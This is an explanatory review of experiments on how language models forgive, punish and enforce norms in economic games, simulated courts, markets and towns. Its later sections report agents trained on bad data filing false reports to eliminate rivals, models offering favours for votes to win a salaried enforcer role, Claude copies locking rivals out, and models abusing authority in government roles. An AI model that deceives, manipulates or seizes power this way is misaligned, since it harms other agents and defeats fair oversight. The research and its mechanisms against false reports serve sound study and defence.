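Only Claude's results allow a useful comparison between betrayals with and without an apology, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every betrayal. In the first experiment, a betrayed Claude player cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one, which is consistent with treating the apology as a reason to forgive.

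Compensation seems to have mattered for Gemini. In the second experiment, its betrayed players always cooperated after receiving compensation, but often defected after an apology without it. Gemini also gave 5 points on average, exactly enough to even out the penalties. However, the players chose when to compensate, so games with compensation may have differed in other ways, such as in the wording of the apology. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore claim only an association between compensation and cooperation.

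Despite Mistral's fall from 21% to 3%, compensation made almost no difference to the model, which rarely forgave a betrayal in either experiment. Many games in the first experiment also described an earlier round, and nearly all of Mistral's cooperation after a betrayal came from games in which that round had gone well. In the 30 comparable games without that history, both players apologised and then defected every time.

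In Claude's games, both players cooperated after 3 of 14 apologies with compensation and 9 of 16 without. Compensation may have made cooperation less likely, but with so few games, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Some of the defections may also have been errors. Option A meant defection, but in one exchange a Claude player proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A. A betrayed player who made the same mistake would seem unforgiving even though it meant to cooperate. The experiment also includes only one model from each developer, so we cannot separate the effect of capability from that of the developer.

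### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

Mistral's players often apologised and then defected, so what a model writes about forgiveness can be a poor guide to what it does. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found the same gap when they changed a model from the inside. They worked with Qwen 2.5 7B and its activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes text. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas, with some instructions that encouraged forgiveness and others that discouraged it. The average difference between the activations in the two cases gave them a "forgiveness" direction, $x$. While the model played a game, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations $a$ at layer 20 of 28:

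$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x$$

A larger $\beta$ should make the model more forgiving. When $\beta$ was larger, GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving in every game. But the model's choices became less forgiving in a costly punishment game, a partner-choice game and a trust game with a partner who had broken trust before.

The trust game suggests why. The model could send a partner up to $100. The game tripled whatever the model sent, and the partner then decided how much to return. With strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent only about $30. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and to mention what it might gain from investing. The steered answers read like advice on repairing a relationship, which often recommends caution.

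Sun and Zhang studied only one small model and used another language model to produce the ratings. Even so, their result is a reason not to judge how readily a model forgives by the tone of its explanations.

### Remorse in a court appeal

Outside games, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested whether a defendant's remorse affects how GPT-4o decides a legal case. It reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges heard a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experiment also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

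The contrast is clearest when the earlier ruling supported the conviction. These are the shares of each group who upheld it:

| Who decided | Remorseful defendant | Unremorseful defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

The judges were far more lenient towards the remorseful defendant, while remorse made almost no difference to the students' or GPT-4o's decisions. The judges' figures are rough because only about eight judges saw each version. Three of the 31 judges also seem to have overturned the conviction by mistake, since their written reasons supported upholding it.

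GPT-4o may have followed the law more closely. The appeal was about whether the defendant was guilty, and regret after a crime normally affects the sentence, not the verdict. Ignoring remorse in this case is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o would ignore it when choosing a punishment. One defendant was a Croat and the other a Serb, so the judges may have responded to nationality as well as remorse.

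However, remorse had no significant effect on GPT-4o, even when Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. In its written reasons, GPT-4o often mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but said the crimes outweighed it.

Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment with newer models, running each at two levels of randomness. Remorse made Llama 4 Scout more lenient at both levels and GPT-4.1 more lenient at one. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to uphold the conviction in one run. It had no significant effect on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash or OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Gemini 3 Pro is among the strongest of these models and Llama 4 Scout is among the weaker ones, so there is no sign that sensitivity to remorse grows with capability.

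The models that responded to remorse had all read the complete case file, while GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received summaries of the longest documents. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed the subtle signs of remorse, but this does not fit their description of the method, at least for GPT-4o. The details about remorse appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. It received summaries of only the earlier ruling and the trial judgment.

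### Who sees the violation

People often let a violation pass because they do not feel entitled to react. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang et al., 2026) tests whether models account for this. Its dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear. 871 people said how different observers would and should react. The possible answers included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting or avoiding the violator, and telling an authority.

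| Observer's relationship to the violator | People expect the observer to do nothing | People expect a direct confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

All six models Rai and colleagues tested predicted too many sanctions in cases where people expected inaction, and were least accurate for strangers. They also exaggerated the link between an observer's emotions and sanctions. In the human answers, the chance of a sanction rose gradually as the emotions grew stronger, but several models predicted a near-certain sanction once the emotions were moderately strong.

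Models gave even harsher answers when asked what an observer should do rather than what one would do, moving from gossip towards verbal confrontation. People preferred restraint in both cases. They expected a fair amount of gossip but did not approve of it.

The human answers are also expectations, and people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. If the 871 raters overestimated enforcement, the models are even further from how people actually behave. Rai and colleagues studied only American norms, so the gap could differ elsewhere.

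The more capable models gave answers somewhat closer to people's. The researchers compared three leading closed models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) with three smaller models that anyone can download. The smaller models overestimated how wrong the violations were, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave ratings similar to people's and Claude rated the violations as less wrong than people did. The smaller models also overestimated gossip the most, by up to 66 percentage points for coworkers and acquaintances. When the observer was a stranger, the closed models shifted towards predicting that the observer would do nothing, but so did the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Greater capability may help a model recognise when people would hold back, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

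Predicting punishment is also different from imposing it. Gemini 3 Pro overestimated how much other people would punish, yet it was the most lenient observer in FairMindSim, where it had to give up points to punish.

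## Does punishment by models keep a group cooperating?

Punishment benefits human groups mainly by getting people to contribute more afterwards. This has seldom happened in groups of language models. Some keep contributing while hardly fining anyone, and others fine each other so heavily that they end up poorer than if nobody had contributed. In one family of models, adding a punishment stage slightly lowered contributions. How often a model punishes therefore doesn't reliably predict whether its punishment helps the group.

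### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models choose whether to play with enforcement. Each round, the seven players choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't, each with its own common fund. In the sanctioning group, a member can spend 1 token to penalize another member by 3 tokens or reward them with 1. Each player has 20 tokens to contribute and another 20 for sanctions, and keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

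Penalties are a strong deterrent in this game. If all seven players join the sanctioning group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 to its contributor, so a player gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. Six penalty tokens, one from each of the other members, take away 18, which is more than the free rider gained. Rewards can have the same effect, but the others would have to give each contributor about 16 tokens more than they give a free rider in every round. However, each penalty destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one player to another.

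The models showed four patterns over the 15 rounds. "Increasingly cooperative" groups reached and sustained high contributions. "Increasingly defecting" groups drifted towards contributing nothing and left the sanctioning group. "No change" groups kept giving about the same moderate amount whatever happened, and "unstable" groups swung between cooperating and free riding. The first four models in the table are non-reasoning models, and the other five are reasoning models.

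| Player | Pattern | Joined the sanctioning group | Contribution (out of 20) | Penalties per reward | Payoff per round | Penalty tokens per player per round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 93% (by the end) | 18.3 | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Increasingly cooperative | 100% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Increasingly cooperative | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
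| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Unstable | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | No change | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | No change | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
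| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 0.9 |

The human figures come from the 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and two colleagues on which the game is based. Llama matched people's contributions and, like them, almost always chose the group with sanctions. But people handed out more penalties than rewards, while every model did the opposite, and three of the four cooperative models used almost no penalties relative to rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt that the models understand deterrence. The prospect of retaliation may also help explain the low use of penalties. The cooperative models cited avoiding retaliation or punishment in 31% of their decisions about sanctions, although the game relabelled the players every round, so nobody could later identify the player who had fined them.

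Joining the sanctioning group did not guarantee cooperation. Players using o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined and still contributed only about half their tokens.

### What the penalties cost

The ratio of penalties to rewards doesn't show how much a model punished, but the payoffs give a rough answer. Across all the players, rewards cancel out, so the average payoff per round is

$$\bar{\pi} = 40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4\,\bar{p}$$

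where $\bar{c}$ is the average contribution and $\bar{p}$ is the average number of penalty tokens each player assigns. The 40 is the two allowances of 20 tokens, and 0.6 is what the group gains from each contributed token. Llama's players contributed 18.7 tokens on average, which should have earned them 51.2. They actually earned 46.8, so penalties seem to have destroyed 4.4 tokens per player, which takes 1.1 penalty tokens each. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for every model. It assumes that nothing else destroyed tokens, and it measures the total amount of punishment, not how often players punished or how harsh each penalty was.

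By this estimate, Llama's players punished about as much as o3-mini's players at medium reasoning. Llama's ratio is still low because its players also gave many rewards, about 18 tokens per player per round if the ratio counts tokens.

Across the nine versions, punishment was only weakly associated with cooperation, with a correlation of about 0.2 between penalty tokens and contributions. GPT-4o contributed the least of the four cooperative models but earned the most of all, because its punishments destroyed almost no tokens. The heaviest punisher, o3-mini at high reasoning, earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

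The results for o3-mini's three reasoning settings also complicate the claim in the paper's title that reasoning corrupts cooperation. The reasoning models as a group contributed less than the others, but o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning increased, and so did its estimated amount of punishment. In single decisions, by contrast, Li and Shirado found that punishment fell for most reasoning models. The high setting and o1-preview each had only one run, so the trend could be due to chance.

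The threat of penalties doesn't seem to have kept Llama cooperating. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues weakened the penalty so that each token spent on it removed only 1 token instead of 3, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens. When they tripled the price of a penalty, it contributed 18.5. Both figures are almost the same as in the main experiment, though each comes from a single run. No version removed the sanctioning group, so the experiment can't show how much Llama would have contributed without it.

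All these models date from early 2025 or before. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent reasoning and non-reasoning models both act selfishly in single-round dilemmas, so the gap between the two kinds may have closed since then.

### Adding punishment to groups of one model family

Teo measured the effect of punishment by running the same groups of Qwen 2.5 models through Herrmann and colleagues' game with and without it. At all six model sizes, contributions in the last round were lower with punishment.

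| Parameters | Last-round contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment | Change | Extra penalty points per extra token contributed | The same in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
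| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raises the last-round contribution by 12.2 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The models do differ from people, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. People's contributions fall over the rounds when they can't punish, and much of the benefit of punishment comes from stopping this fall. The models' contributions stayed level or rose without punishment, so there was less to prevent. None of the six model sizes could have gained 12.2 tokens without exceeding the maximum of 20. Punishment also doesn't help every group of people this much, and it did not help the Athens students at all. Teo gives no margins of error, and the smallest changes, −0.25 and −0.51, may be due to chance.

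One possible reason for the fall is antisocial punishment, since the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters fined high contributors more. If the estimates count points from the whole group, each extra token a player contributed increased that player's fines by 1.2 to 1.9 tokens. Contributing a token already costs a player 0.6 tokens, so the fines made it three to four times as expensive. Antisocial punishment can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 3-billion model showed no such tendency and its contributions fell the most. The 32-billion model punished low contributors and still gained nothing.

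Teo tested whether the models were taking revenge, a likely motive for antisocial punishment among people, by correlating the punishment a player received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlations were close to zero at every model size, between −0.13 and 0.12. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models also punished high contributors in the first round, before any player had been fined. Teo concludes that these models react to whichever contribution stands out most.

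The models may have taken no revenge simply because they didn't know about the fines, which might also explain why punishment brought no benefit. The published prompt for choosing penalties lists only the current round's contributions, so players can't tell from it whether anyone has fined them. The prompt for choosing a contribution doesn't mention the punishment stage, and its record of earlier rounds gives only contributions and the player's own earnings. If these were the only prompts, a fined player could at most notice that it had earned less than expected. People in the original experiment knew that punishment was coming and how much of it they had received. Teo's result may therefore reflect what the models knew more than how they respond to punishment.

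### Does the word "punishment" matter?

A model might cut its contributions because the word "punishment" makes the game seem hostile. Teo tested this by giving the penalty four different names while keeping its costs and effects the same. The table shows last-round contributions.

| Parameters | No penalty stage | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
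| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Contributions fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of size and name, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the name. The harshness of the word "punishment" doesn't explain the drop, because contributions at three of the four sizes were highest when the prompt used that word.

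The size of the effect depends on what the penalty is called. The main results match the figures for "deduction", and another name would have given quite different ones. For the 14-billion model, contributions fall by 1.8 tokens when the penalty is called "punishment" and by 6.6 when it is called "points". The economic cost of the penalty was the same under all four names, and the differences between names are often larger than the effect in the main results, so Teo's conclusion that this cost lowers contributions doesn't follow.

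Teo warns that the estimates of whom the models punish are so unstable that they need replication. The models also probably punished more than the software recorded, because unreadable answers counted as zero.

### Rules that models write for themselves

A group could also agree on a rule about punishment instead of leaving it to each player. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that models vote for with rules that a search program finds. Groups of six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, played a 40-round public goods game, gathered resources on a grid, or traded goods. In the public goods game, each player received 10 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. A player could spend up to 3 tokens on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, the game removed the poorest player.

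In the voting condition, players started with no rules. Every ten rounds, each player could propose up to two rule changes, and a majority vote decided which passed. Niranjani and colleagues call this deliberation, but they switched off the debate stage, so players gave written reasons without discussing the proposals. In the search condition, a language model wrote candidate sets of rules before the game, a program scored them in simulated games, and the model revised the better ones over 30 rounds of search. The winning set for the public goods game told players to contribute all 10 tokens, to spend 1 token punishing anyone who had contributed less, and to announce that they would contribute fully.

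None of the 30 groups that voted on their rules adopted costly punishment by other players. Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. However, 29 of the 30 groups adopted other penalties, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little. These groups were willing to penalise members but assumed that the system would collect the fines. It did not, so the rules had no effect unless players chose to follow them.

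The comparison is also uneven. Only 10 of the 30 groups played the public goods game, the only one of the three games with a punishment action. The published prompt for proposing rules doesn't mention that action, but the prompt for the search program describes it and gives its price. The tally covers only rules that passed a vote, so it would miss any punishment rule a group rejected.

### Did the punishment rule do the work?

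The rules from the search produced much better results in the public goods game. Niranjani and colleagues measured success with a stability score,

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C$$

where $P$ is the group's wealth as a share of what full cooperation would produce, $V$ is the share of players who survive to the end and $C$ is the share of tokens that players spend on punishment. Because removed players stop earning, even a fully cooperative group can reach a $P$ of only 0.75.

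| Source of the rules | Wealth ($P$) | Stability score ($S$) | Tokens spent on punishment (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.48 | 0.336 | 1.9% |
| Players' votes | 0.56 | 0.376 | 1.2% |
| Search program | 0.74 | 0.472 | About 0% |

The paper gives $C$ as zero in every public goods run, but its scores contradict this. One group without rules had a $P$ of 0.434. Survival always adds 0.1 to the score, so without any punishment this group would have scored 0.317. Its published score is 0.310, which implies that its players spent about 3.5% of their tokens punishing each other. The last column of the table averages this estimate over the ten runs in each condition.

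Extra runs with a multiplier of 1 support the same conclusion. At that multiplier, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so groups that never punished would all end equally rich. The groups without rules ended 13% poorer than those using the search program's rules.

The groups with a rule requiring punishment punished least, because nearly everyone contributed everything and there was almost nobody to punish. Niranjani and colleagues credit the punishment rule with much of the improvement, and the threat of a fine may have helped. But they did not test the instruction to contribute 10 tokens without the punishment rule, and that instruction alone could have produced the same result.

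Enforcing a norm helps only if the norm is good for the group. When the multiplier was 0.75, each contributed token lost a quarter of its value, so players did best by keeping everything. The rules from the search still required full contributions. Groups that followed them scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups without rules and 0.536 for groups that voted on their own.

### Punishment compared with prevention

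*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared punishment with other ways of preventing cheating. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good and needed two others, so they had to trade. Any of them could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added traders that always cheated. Over 200 rounds, honest traders gained an average of 1,209 points when they could only send messages, and 1,556 when they could also hand a trade to a mediator that guaranteed both deliveries. They gained only 685 when they could instead pay to punish others, which ranked last of the eight arrangements.

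Ng and Shen's explanation is that traders left punishment to others. That could explain why punishment didn't help, but not why traders did so much worse than with messages alone. They were already doing worse in the first 50 rounds, before any permanent cheats arrived, gaining 189 points with punishment and 318 without. Either ordinary traders were fining one another or the option to punish disrupted trade in some other way. The paper doesn't report how often anyone punished, and each arrangement had only one run.

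Other experiments also support prevention. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which studied rule enforcement in a simulated society of models, reports that prevention worked better than punishment. Tewolde and colleagues found that binding contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models, but they did not test costly punishment.

Punishment can work among models when someone else decides who punishes. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned each agent a strategy, and some strategies required punishing both defectors and those who failed to punish them. The agents reliably followed these instructions, and the population shifted towards cooperative strategies as penalties became harsher. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an experiment called Law in Silico, in which simulated crime fell when agents expected harsher punishment. These results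 suggest that models can respond to a credible penalty, but they don't show that models left to themselves will punish the right players.

### Why the punishment rate is a poor measure of enforcement

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of how often models punish with what their punishment achieves. It reports the experiment with Claude and Gemini agents mentioned earlier, in which twelve copies of a model played a donation game where the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. After each game, the richest half survived and passed their strategies on to new players, for ten generations. In one version, donors could also give up resources to take twice as much from the recipient.

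| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of adding punishment on the group's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large fall |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rise |

Of the three models, the one that punished most also lost most. Claude, the only one that gained, punished about four times in 7,200 encounters, a figure worked out from its punishment rate, with 72 encounters per game, two games per generation and five runs. So few punishments can hardly have caused the gain directly. The threat of punishment may have caused it, since the prompt reminded players that others might punish them, or the gain may be chance, because Claude's results varied widely between runs. All three models are now old, and the ranking may not apply to their successors.

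Contributions can also be a misleading measure of success. In the ten-round public goods game in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, letting four different models send each other one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of their tokens. But average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5, because players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for free riding and punishment.

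Some of these results also depend on goals that the researchers supplied. Vallinder and Hughes told players to finish with as many resources as possible, and Ng and Shen told traders to care only about their own gains. *In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that such games show that models can sustain norms, but don't show what models would care about without a score to maximise. For example, a model buying supplies for a company may be told to get a good deal and have training that inclines it to help the seller, without being scored on either.

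A low punishment rate in a repeated group may also mean only that there was nobody to punish, which may be why the two Qwen3 models never fined anyone. To judge enforcement, we therefore need to know whom the players punished, whether the punished players contributed more afterwards, and whether the gain exceeded the cost of the fines. In FairMindSim and similar experiments, the observer never sees what the divider does next, so a high punishment rate shows that the observer is willing to punish, but not whether the punishment does any good.

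## What happens when the enforcer can gain from punishing?

When agents compete, penalizing one can benefit the others, so each has a reason to accuse innocent rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that some models make such accusations without anyone training or telling them to. Their best mechanism for handling reports removed about half as many innocent agents as the simplest one, while removing the same share of violators.

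In most of the earlier games, punishing brought the enforcer no direct gain. An observer who fined a stranger only lost points, and a player who fined a free rider gained only if the free rider later contributed more. Teo's Qwen models fined high contributors but gained nothing by it. The donation game with Claude and Gemini agents was a partial exception, because only the richest half survived and a player could improve its rank by spending resources to make a rival poorer. Punishment rates alone can't show whether any player punished to improve its rank.

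### Three environments where rivals compete

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulations of up to 15 rounds. Agents in each were supposed to follow written norms and could report each other for breaking them.

- In the social media simulation, each agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users can each vote for one post. The norms forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot simulation, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the winner, who gets 1 point.
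- In the fishery, each agent can take up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake that holds at most 3,000. The norms require sustainable fishing.

Under the simplest mechanism, any report removes its target immediately, and the target earns nothing from then on. Agents lose nothing by reporting, so this is not costly punishment, and the results measure whom agents report and how often, not how severely they punish.

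In the social media simulation, removing a rival leaves more votes for the remaining agents. If 32 agents share 64 votes, they average two each, and if half of them are removed, the rest average four. Removals can also leave more fish for each remaining agent in the fishery, where the lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, or about 11 each for 20 agents and 22 each for 10. The chatbot agents have less to gain. A removal creates no extra matches, so it helps an agent win only if the removed rival was stronger than the average opponent. It may also move the agent up the leaderboard.

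### False reports without instructions

Half the agents in each simulation were "good" and half were "bad". All were based on Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model. To make one kind of bad agent, Ye and Steinhardt trained the model further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more broadly. The matching good agents received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain a difference between the two groups.

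In the social media and chatbot simulations, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports were false, and the simplest mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Bad agents were also much more likely to write, in their reasoning, that a report would eliminate a competitor. In the fishery, however, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt interpret this as strategy, since an agent that overfishes is both a norm violator and the rival most worth removing, whereas an advertiser gains as much from removing an honest competitor as from removing a dishonest one.

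The evidence that agents report strategically is mixed. Removing one rival from a group of 16 advertisers raises the average by 0.27 votes, about 17 times as much as in a group of 64, yet bad agents filed false reports at about the same rate in both. This suggests that the agents were not calculating their gains closely, but it doesn't rule out strategy, because even a tiny gain justifies a report that has no downside.

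The chatbot result is also less spontaneous than it appears, because the prompt told every agent to think about its leaderboard standing and whether its last opponent had broken a norm that it should report. The good agents got the same prompt, so the difference between the groups still comes from their training. The social media simulation had no such hint, so it provides cleaner evidence.

Some reports that counted as false were probably true, because the model that judged violations missed many of them. A stronger judge found violations by 13% of the agents that the first judge had cleared in the social media simulation, and by 28% in the chatbot simulation. These errors make both groups' reports look less accurate than they were.

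Ye and Steinhardt made other bad agents using only prompts. In the social media and chatbot simulations, telling agents to win at all costs raised false reports only modestly. False reports approached the level of the specially trained agents only when the prompt also hinted at misusing enforcement. In the fishery, the same instruction to win led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

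Ye and Steinhardt did not test whether stronger models misuse reports more than weaker ones. They found the same pattern in GPT-OSS-120B, but that is only one more model, and it comes from a different developer. False reports rose when they increased the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, but this made the model more misaligned, not more capable.

### Making false reports unprofitable

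Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other mechanisms. In "Checked", a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) examines each report, and the target is removed only if that model finds a clear violation. A false accuser loses nothing and can try again. "Backfire" adds a penalty by removing the accuser when a report fails the check, but it punishes an honest agent that makes one mistake as severely as a habitual liar.

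The other two mechanisms, "RepVote" and "EscRepVote", give each agent a reputation based on its past reports:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + \phi(f)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of reports that passed the check, $f$ is the number that failed, and $\phi(f)$ is the penalty for the failures. A new agent's reputation is 2/3, just enough for one report to trigger a check. If an accuser's reputation is lower, the target is checked only after further reports bring its accusers' combined reputation to 2/3. False accusers lose influence but stay in the simulation unless others report them successfully.

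In RepVote, a failed report counts as much as a successful one, so $\phi(f) = f$. An agent can therefore mix true reports with false ones and keep much of its influence. Tripling the penalty reduces that influence without removing it. EscRepVote penalizes each failure more than the last, with $\phi(f) = 3(1 + 2 + \dots + f)$.

| Agent's record | Equal penalty (RepVote) | Triple penalty | Escalating penalty (EscRepVote) |
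|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 failed | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 successful, 10 failed | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 50 successful, 50 failed | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

An agent that files 10 false reports needs 20 successful reports to have a reputation of 2/3 under the equal penalty, 60 under the triple penalty and 330 under the escalating penalty.

Over a long run, the escalating penalty silences honest agents too. If 5% of an honest agent's reports fail the check, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter much, but a real platform would need some way to stop counting old mistakes.

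### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of innocent agents it removed. A score of 1 means it removed both at the same rate, and a higher score means it was better at singling out violators. They tested four kinds of bad agent in each of three simulations, for a total of 12 settings. The first three columns of scores are for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code.

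| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbot | Fishery | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings where it ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 3 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 11 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable, but not always the best. Backfire scored highest in five of the six settings where prompts encouraged agents to misuse enforcement, because agents that file many false reports soon get themselves removed. But Backfire did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation with specially trained agents. EscRepVote removed violators more slowly in some settings because it has to wait for other agents to report them.

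Small differences between these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated EscRepVote with half as many runs, its social media score was 3.40 instead of 2.76.

EscRepVote's checking model processed less text than Checked's in 8 of the 12 settings. The amount ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's and averaged about 99%. The improvement in accuracy therefore required almost no extra checking on average, though a platform could need much more in a bad case.

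### Paid accusers and paid managers

Penalties for false reports may also discourage true ones. Ng and Shen tested a court as one arrangement in a market of DeepSeek-V3 traders. Traders paid a fee of 1 point to file a complaint. Victims received 3 points if their complaint succeeded, and traders who filed a false one were fined a further 2 points. Honest traders gained 852 points on average, about 30% less than with messages alone. Ng and Shen think that the fee and the fine kept victims away. But the court checked complaints against a public record of trades, so a true complaint should nearly always have succeeded and left the victim 2 points better off. Each arrangement was run only once, so the cause of the lower gains is uncertain.

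An enforcer can also gain from holding the power to punish. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models elected a manager who could fine the others in a public goods game. When the job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began privately offering favours for votes. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns and Claude's from 20 to 24, while GPT-4o made none with or without the salary. Claude also warned other players privately about punishment, always while campaigning for the job. These results cover how models compete for the power to punish, but not whom they punish once they have it. They come from five runs per condition without margins of error, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

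Evidence on whether stronger models abuse power more is indirect and inconsistent. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave models government roles under three political systems and measured the share of runs with a clear abuse of authority. Averaged over the three systems, this share rose from 60% to 100% as Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, then fell to 93% at 9 billion. But it was 49% for GPT-5 mini and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both more capable than these Qwen models.

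Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict between three copies of a Claude model that were given contradictory instructions. The copies soon assumed that their rivals were sabotaging them, and many locked each other out. With Mythos 5, one of the strongest models tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not simply make them gentler.

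### Enforcing rules in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* reports four studies from November 2026 in which sanctions failed to stop the main offender. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and ran 79 simulations of a town with ten agents, all using one Grok model. Agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to buildings. The researchers reconstructed the town from *Emergence World* (2026), where identical starting conditions led to outcomes ranging from stable government to the death of the whole population. They chose Grok because its town in that study was the most violent.

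The second and third studies compared sanctions with software that blocked crimes before they happened. An agent could report a crime, and the offender was sanctioned if witness evidence or a signed record of every action proved the crime. The table shows total crimes over five runs. Runs lasted three simulated days in the second study and two in the third, so the columns are not directly comparable.

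| Enforcement | Second study (reports only at the police station) | Third study (reports from anywhere) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | – |
| Sanctions, witness evidence | 267 | 154 |
| Sanctions, signed record | 260 | 118 |
| Crimes blocked in advance | 0 | – |

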